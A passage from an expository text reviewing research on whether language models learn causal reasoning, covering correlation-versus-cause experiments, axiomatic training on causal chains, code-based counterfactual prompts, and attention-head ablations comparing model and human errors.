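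A common cause is only one way for two things to go together without the first causing the second. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also lists reverse causation, selection bias and chance. A conditional that predicts well may rest on any of these, but some questions depend on which it is:

| Question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|
| The needle has fallen. Is a storm coming? | The conditional |
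| If I push the needle down, will that bring a storm? | Knowledge of what causes storms |
| The needle fell and a storm came. Would it have come if I had held the needle up? | Knowledge of what causes storms, and of the air pressure that day |

The last question is a counterfactual, which asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

### When models take a correlation for a cause

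In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small transformers on records from artificial worlds, in an experiment with the same structure as the barometer example. In the 50 test worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes high values of X go with low values of Y. The models had to predict Y after an intervention on X. Each of the table's three rows is a separately trained model, and every training question was about an intervention.

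| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The model with only observations had little chance, since a few observations can't reveal a hidden common cause. When Xun removed the observations from the mixed prompts, without retraining the model, it gave the right direction in seven of nine worlds. So the model could use the records of interventions, but the correlation in the observations had usually overridden them.

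Language models make similar mistakes with sentences. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, fine-tuned models on artificial statements about events. The models tended to infer that X causes Y when the text mentioned X first. When the order of mention was randomised, they inferred that X causes Y if X happened first. They also struggled to infer causes from counterfactuals. The barometer sentence mentions the needle first, and the needle also moves first, so either habit would lead a model to conclude that the needle causes the storm.

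### Training on sentences with "causes"

If conditionals don't teach a model about causes, sentences that state causes explicitly might. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, trained a 67-million-parameter transformer from scratch on examples of the single rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A typical example is "Mhb causes iqB. iqB causes G. Does G cause iqB?", with the answer "No". The names are random strings of one to three characters.

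The training chains had three to six items. One training set contained only forward chains, in which each sentence starts with the item that ended the one before. Another had 132,000 forward chains and 42,000 in which each link was reversed with a probability of 50%. The tests used longer chains and graphs with branches, where guessing would score 50%:

| Test | Trained on forward chains only | Trained with some links reversed |
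|---|---|---|
| 15 items, all links forward | 87% | 66% |
| 15 items, links in mixed directions | 53% | 73% |
| Branching graph with 5 items | 72% | 88% |
| Branching graph with 12 items | 62% | 68% |

The figures for branching graphs come from networks with a rotary encoding, a common way to represent word positions. The other figures come from networks with no explicit position encoding.

Varied training made the network better at everything except long forward chains. The clearest sign of what the less varied training had taught is the test with completely reversed chains, such as "B causes A. C causes B. D causes C." In a forward chain, one item causes another exactly when the text mentions it first, so a network can answer every training question from the order of mention. In the reversed chain above, this shortcut gives the right answer for A and B but for none of the other five pairs.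 If the questions cover all pairs equally, we can work out what the shortcut would score:

| Items in the reversed chain | Score of the order-of-mention shortcut | Trained on forward chains only | Trained with some links reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 41% | 98% |
| 4 | 17% | 24% | 96% |
| 5 | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 6 | 7% | 13% | 91% |

The network trained on forward chains scored far below chance, and its accuracy fell in nearly the same way as the shortcut's. It had probably learned mostly about word order, the same cue that Joshi and colleagues' models wrongly relied on. Reversing some links in training makes the shortcut fail, and variety helped in the same way in Kawata and colleagues' copying experiment.

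The other network's success on reversed chains is less impressive than it looks. Vashishtha and colleagues describe such chains as absent from training, but reversing links at random sometimes reverses every link in a chain. They report about 12,000 completely reversed chains in a similar training set with 73,000 randomly reversed ones, so the network's own training set probably has several thousand.

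The network's accuracy also depended on the length of the names, which shouldn't matter to a template that works with any filler. With rotary encoding, the network trained on varied chains fell to chance when names were eight to ten characters long, even on three-item chains and even though the characters were familiar. Without explicit position encoding, it scored 100% on three-item chains and 69% on nine-item chains.

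### Causes, or any relation that forms chains?

The task in this training is to follow links from one item to another, much like chaining rules of the form A>B in Maltoni and Ferrara's experiment. It does not depend on what "causes" means, so the network would have learned the same answers if every example had said "is upstream of" instead. The network had a vocabulary of 69 tokens and was not trained on any sentences about ice or storms.

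Causes don't always form chains this way either. A falling rock makes a hiker duck, and ducking keeps the hiker safe, but it would be odd to conclude that the falling rock keeps the hiker safe. Vashishtha and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only causal systems in which the rule holds.

They also taught models d-separation, a rule more closely tied to causes. It uses a diagram of causes to determine which things are independent once we know certain others. For example, the needle and the storm are independent once we know the air pressure. To apply the rule, a model must distinguish a common cause from a common effect, which following a chain doesn't require. The small network was 70% accurate on branching graphs with 5 items but only 52% accurate with 12. Fine-tuning on these examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from about 48% to 80% with 5 items and 67% with 12.

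Fine-tuning Llama also improved its results on two existing tests with different wording:

| Test | Fine-tuned on | Before | After | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, yes-or-no questions about d-separation | d-separation | 60% | 70% | 63% |
| CLEAR, multiple-choice questions about d-separation | d-separation | 33% | 50% | 37% |
| Corr2Cause, inferring causes from correlations (F1) | Chains of causes | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

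These gains suggest that the model learned more than the format of the examples, but they are smaller than they look. The CLEAR scores are consistent with only 30 questions of each type, which would make the gains three and five questions. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right, which rose to 28% on Corr2Cause, with the share of true claims the model identifies, which rose to 57%. Most of its "yes" answers were therefore still wrong, and its overall accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%. The reported figures imply that about 15% of the claims are true, so always answering "no" would be about 85% accurate, though its F1 would be zero.

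Unlike the small network, Llama had already learned how "causes" is used from a great deal of ordinary text, so the fine-tuning might have improved its use of that knowledge. Fine-tuning another copy on the same examples, with "causes" replaced by "is upstream of", would test this. If that copy improved as much, the benefit would come from practice in following links. Neither version would show whether the model understands interventions, because none of the training questions is about what happens when someone changes something.

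### Program code with "if"

Conditional statements in code are a more promising source of causal knowledge than if-then sentences, because changing the condition changes what the program does next. However, the condition may still be only evidence of the event the program describes. In `if needle_low: print("Storm coming")`, setting `needle_low` to true makes the program print a warning but doesn't cause a storm.

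Liu and colleagues tested whether models trained mostly on code are better at two tasks with short stories. In one, the model reads the beginning and end of a story and writes what could have happened in between. In the other, it reads a complete story and a change to an early event, then rewrites the ending with as few changes as possible. For example, if a family catches four big trout instead of nothing, the new ending should no longer have them go home disappointed.

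They compared three pairs of related models. The table gives the models' BLEU scores for rewriting endings when given instructions in ordinary English. BLEU counts the short sequences of words that an answer shares with endings people wrote.

| General model and code model | Without an example | With one example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 18.7 and 57.2 | 49.9 and 77.2 |
| Qwen1.5 and CodeQwen1.5 | 0.0 and 41.4 | 63.4 and 63.1 |
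| GPT-3 and Codex | 49.0 and 55.1 | Not tested |

The code models did better than the general models when given no example, but a single example eliminated the difference between the two Qwen models. The general Qwen model must have been able to do the task but given the wrong kind of answer without an example. A large difference remained for Llama. The GPT-3 comparison is harder to interpret because this version of GPT-3 was made by fine-tuning Codex to follow instructions. CodeQwen did slightly worse than Qwen on the task of filling in the middle of a story.

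Liu and colleagues then wrote the tasks as programs, with each event as a function. For the first task, the program runs `premise()`, and then `if hypothesis(): ending()`. This usually helped both kinds of model. To find out why, they changed one feature of the program at a time. Codex's BLEU scores were:

| Version of the program | Filling in the middle | Rewriting the ending |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.7 | 66.8 |
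| No task instruction | 12.1 | 55.4 |
| Functions renamed A, B and so on | 15.1 | 65.4 |
| Events listed in sequence, without "if" | 9.6 | 43.4 |
| Functions renamed and put in the wrong places | 7.9 | 16.0 |
| Translated into Java | 16.5 | 71.1 |

The conditional structure affected Codex's performance much more than the names or the programming language did. Performance fell most when the functions were put in the wrong places, which can mean swapping the condition with its result. Codex therefore used the structure to determine which event depended on which, even without informative names. This is good evidence of a routine for tracking roles in code, but the program already supplied the causal structure, so the model didn't have to discover it.

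Human ratings also raise doubt about how much of the improvement was in causal reasoning, because the code prompts mainly helped Mixtral, a general model, preserve the original ending. Judges compared endings that Mixtral wrote with code prompts and with English prompts. For preserving the original ending, they preferred the code version in 51% of cases and the English version in 10.5%. For fitting the changed event, which depends most on cause and effect, they preferred the code version in 23% and the English version in 21.5%.

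Finally, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 4,085 pieces of code with conditional statements. As a control, they used the same amount of code without any. The BLEU scores for rewriting endings from English prompts were:

| Model | Before | Code with conditionals | Code without conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18.7 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 44.3 | 51.7 | 46.2 |

Training on code clearly helped, but including conditionals in that code made almost no difference for Llama 2. Conditionals accounted for most of DeepSeek's improvement with English prompts, but with code prompts, DeepSeek did slightly better after training on code without them. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that "if" in code teaches causal reasoning.

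How a model learns from conditional code may matter more than the amount of code. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on programs with if-else statements and a hidden number. Given one input and its output, the model had to work out what the hidden number could be, change the input while keeping that number the same, and calculate the new output. The counterfactual question about the barometer requires the same three steps, with air pressure as the hidden quantity.

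The researchers either trained the models to imitate a stronger model's written solutions or used reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the share of completely correct answers was:

| Programs | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-else statements, as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer, nested if-else statements | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
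| While-loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Reinforcement learning also improved the models' answers to counterfactual word problems in English, while imitation didn't. Models trained by imitation learned something close to a narrow template, a method that worked for if-else programs of various lengths but not for loops. Reinforcement learning produced a more general method, although the model still got most of the loops wrong, often because it miscalculated.

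### The same mistakes in people and models

People know a lot about causes, but they make mistakes that depend on seemingly irrelevant words. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models 433 short problems about everyday situations. One is "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets", with the choices "warmer" and "colder". The expected answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. Other problems ask which way someone is facing, what happens to a glass when Ali bumps a lamp, or what must have caused a given result. None of the problems is an if-then sentence, so they test causal knowledge more than the use of conditionals.

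People gave the expected answer 71% of the time. Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched their pattern of answers, gave the expected answer 61% of the time. Across 22 groups of problems, its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. Both did worse on problems where Ali turned around near a painting to the north than on problems where Ali turned around near a city to the north, although turning around doesn't change which way north is.

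In a follow-up that changed only the object, 79% of people answered that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Gemma was even more sensitive to such changes than people were, and its pattern matched theirs moderately well (a correlation of 0.40). In a second group, people who got a problem wrong tended to get it wrong again later, so they weren't just guessing.

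Some of these mistakes may be reasonable interpretations. When a story mentions stew and then a stove, a listener might assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, even if the story leaves that step out. A mention of coffee is less likely to prompt this assumption. Mary's promise of money for mowing the lawn raised the same problem.

### Heads that respond to content or structure

Studdiford and Lupyan wanted to know whether the models matched people because of general knowledge of causal structure or because of associations with particular words. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the structure and therefore the answer, for example by replacing "North of" with "South of". Three other variants changed only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain, and left the answer the same. They studied attention heads, which they call "neurons".

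They patched activations one head at a time and measured how much each variant changed the model's preference for the right answer. For some of the analysis, they estimated this effect instead of measuring it. They classed a head as content-sensitive if changes in content had a larger effect than changes in structure, and as structure-sensitive if the reverse was true. This measure is relative, so a head that carries both kinds of information equally would be in neither group.

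Finally, they zeroed the outputs of the top heads in each group, removing up to half of all the heads. The table gives the average difference between the effects of removing content-sensitive heads and removing other heads. The "lead" is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one.

| Comparison | Correlation with people, Gemma 4 12B | Lead of the right answer, Gemma 4 12B | Correlation with people, 15 models | Lead of the right answer, 15 models |
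|---|---|---|---|---|
| With removing structure-sensitive heads | −0.20 | −0.42 | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| With removing random heads | −0.21 | +0.65 | −0.12 | −0.26 |

Removing content-sensitive heads reduced the similarity between the models' answers and people's more than removing either of the other groups of heads. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models answer like people because the models use pattern matching, and that people's everyday causal reasoning probably works similarly.

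### Being like people and being right

There is good evidence that content-sensitive heads help make these models' answers resemble people's, but it doesn't show how the models get answers right. In Gemma 4 12B, removing content-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance to people more than removing random heads did, but it left the right answer with a larger lead. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads was worse than removing random heads on both measures, though the statistical evidence was much weaker for accuracy than for resemblance.

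The measure of resemblance also puts a general routine at a disadvantage. Suppose a model's lead for the right answer on problem i is

lead(i) = g + c(i)

where g is the contribution of a general routine that helps equally with every problem, and c(i) is the effect of the particular content. The correlation between this lead and people's accuracy depends only on c(i), because adding the same number to every lead doesn't change a correlation. Removing the general routine could make the model much less accurate without making its pattern of answers any less human. A real routine wouldn't help equally with everything, but the example explains why a small effect on the correlation is weak evidence that structure-sensitive heads are unimportant.

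The accuracy results are more relevant to the question of a template. They count somewhat against the importance of the structure-sensitive heads, since removing those reduced accuracy less than removing content-sensitive heads, both in Gemma and across the 15 models. But content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where removing a head can disrupt everything that comes later. The random heads came from anywhere in the model, so they don't control for this. Choosing random heads from the same layers, as Nguyen and colleagues did, would make the comparison fairer.

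A good reasoner should also respond differently to a falling glass than to a falling cushion. Sensitivity to content is therefore a mistake only when the content is irrelevant, as with the painting and the city.

The most accurate models were less like people because they avoided many human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 gave the expected answer 90% of the time, and GPT-5.2 87%. Studdiford and Lupyan didn't examine either model's internal activity, but they suggest that these models may have learned to form abstractions suited to the task, without having more abstract representations in general. It's also possible that these models rely more on a general routine. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before answering, and in other models, writing out the steps reduced the influence of plausibility on judgements of logical validity. The heads that make Gemma err like a person may have little to do with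 how either model gets the answer right.
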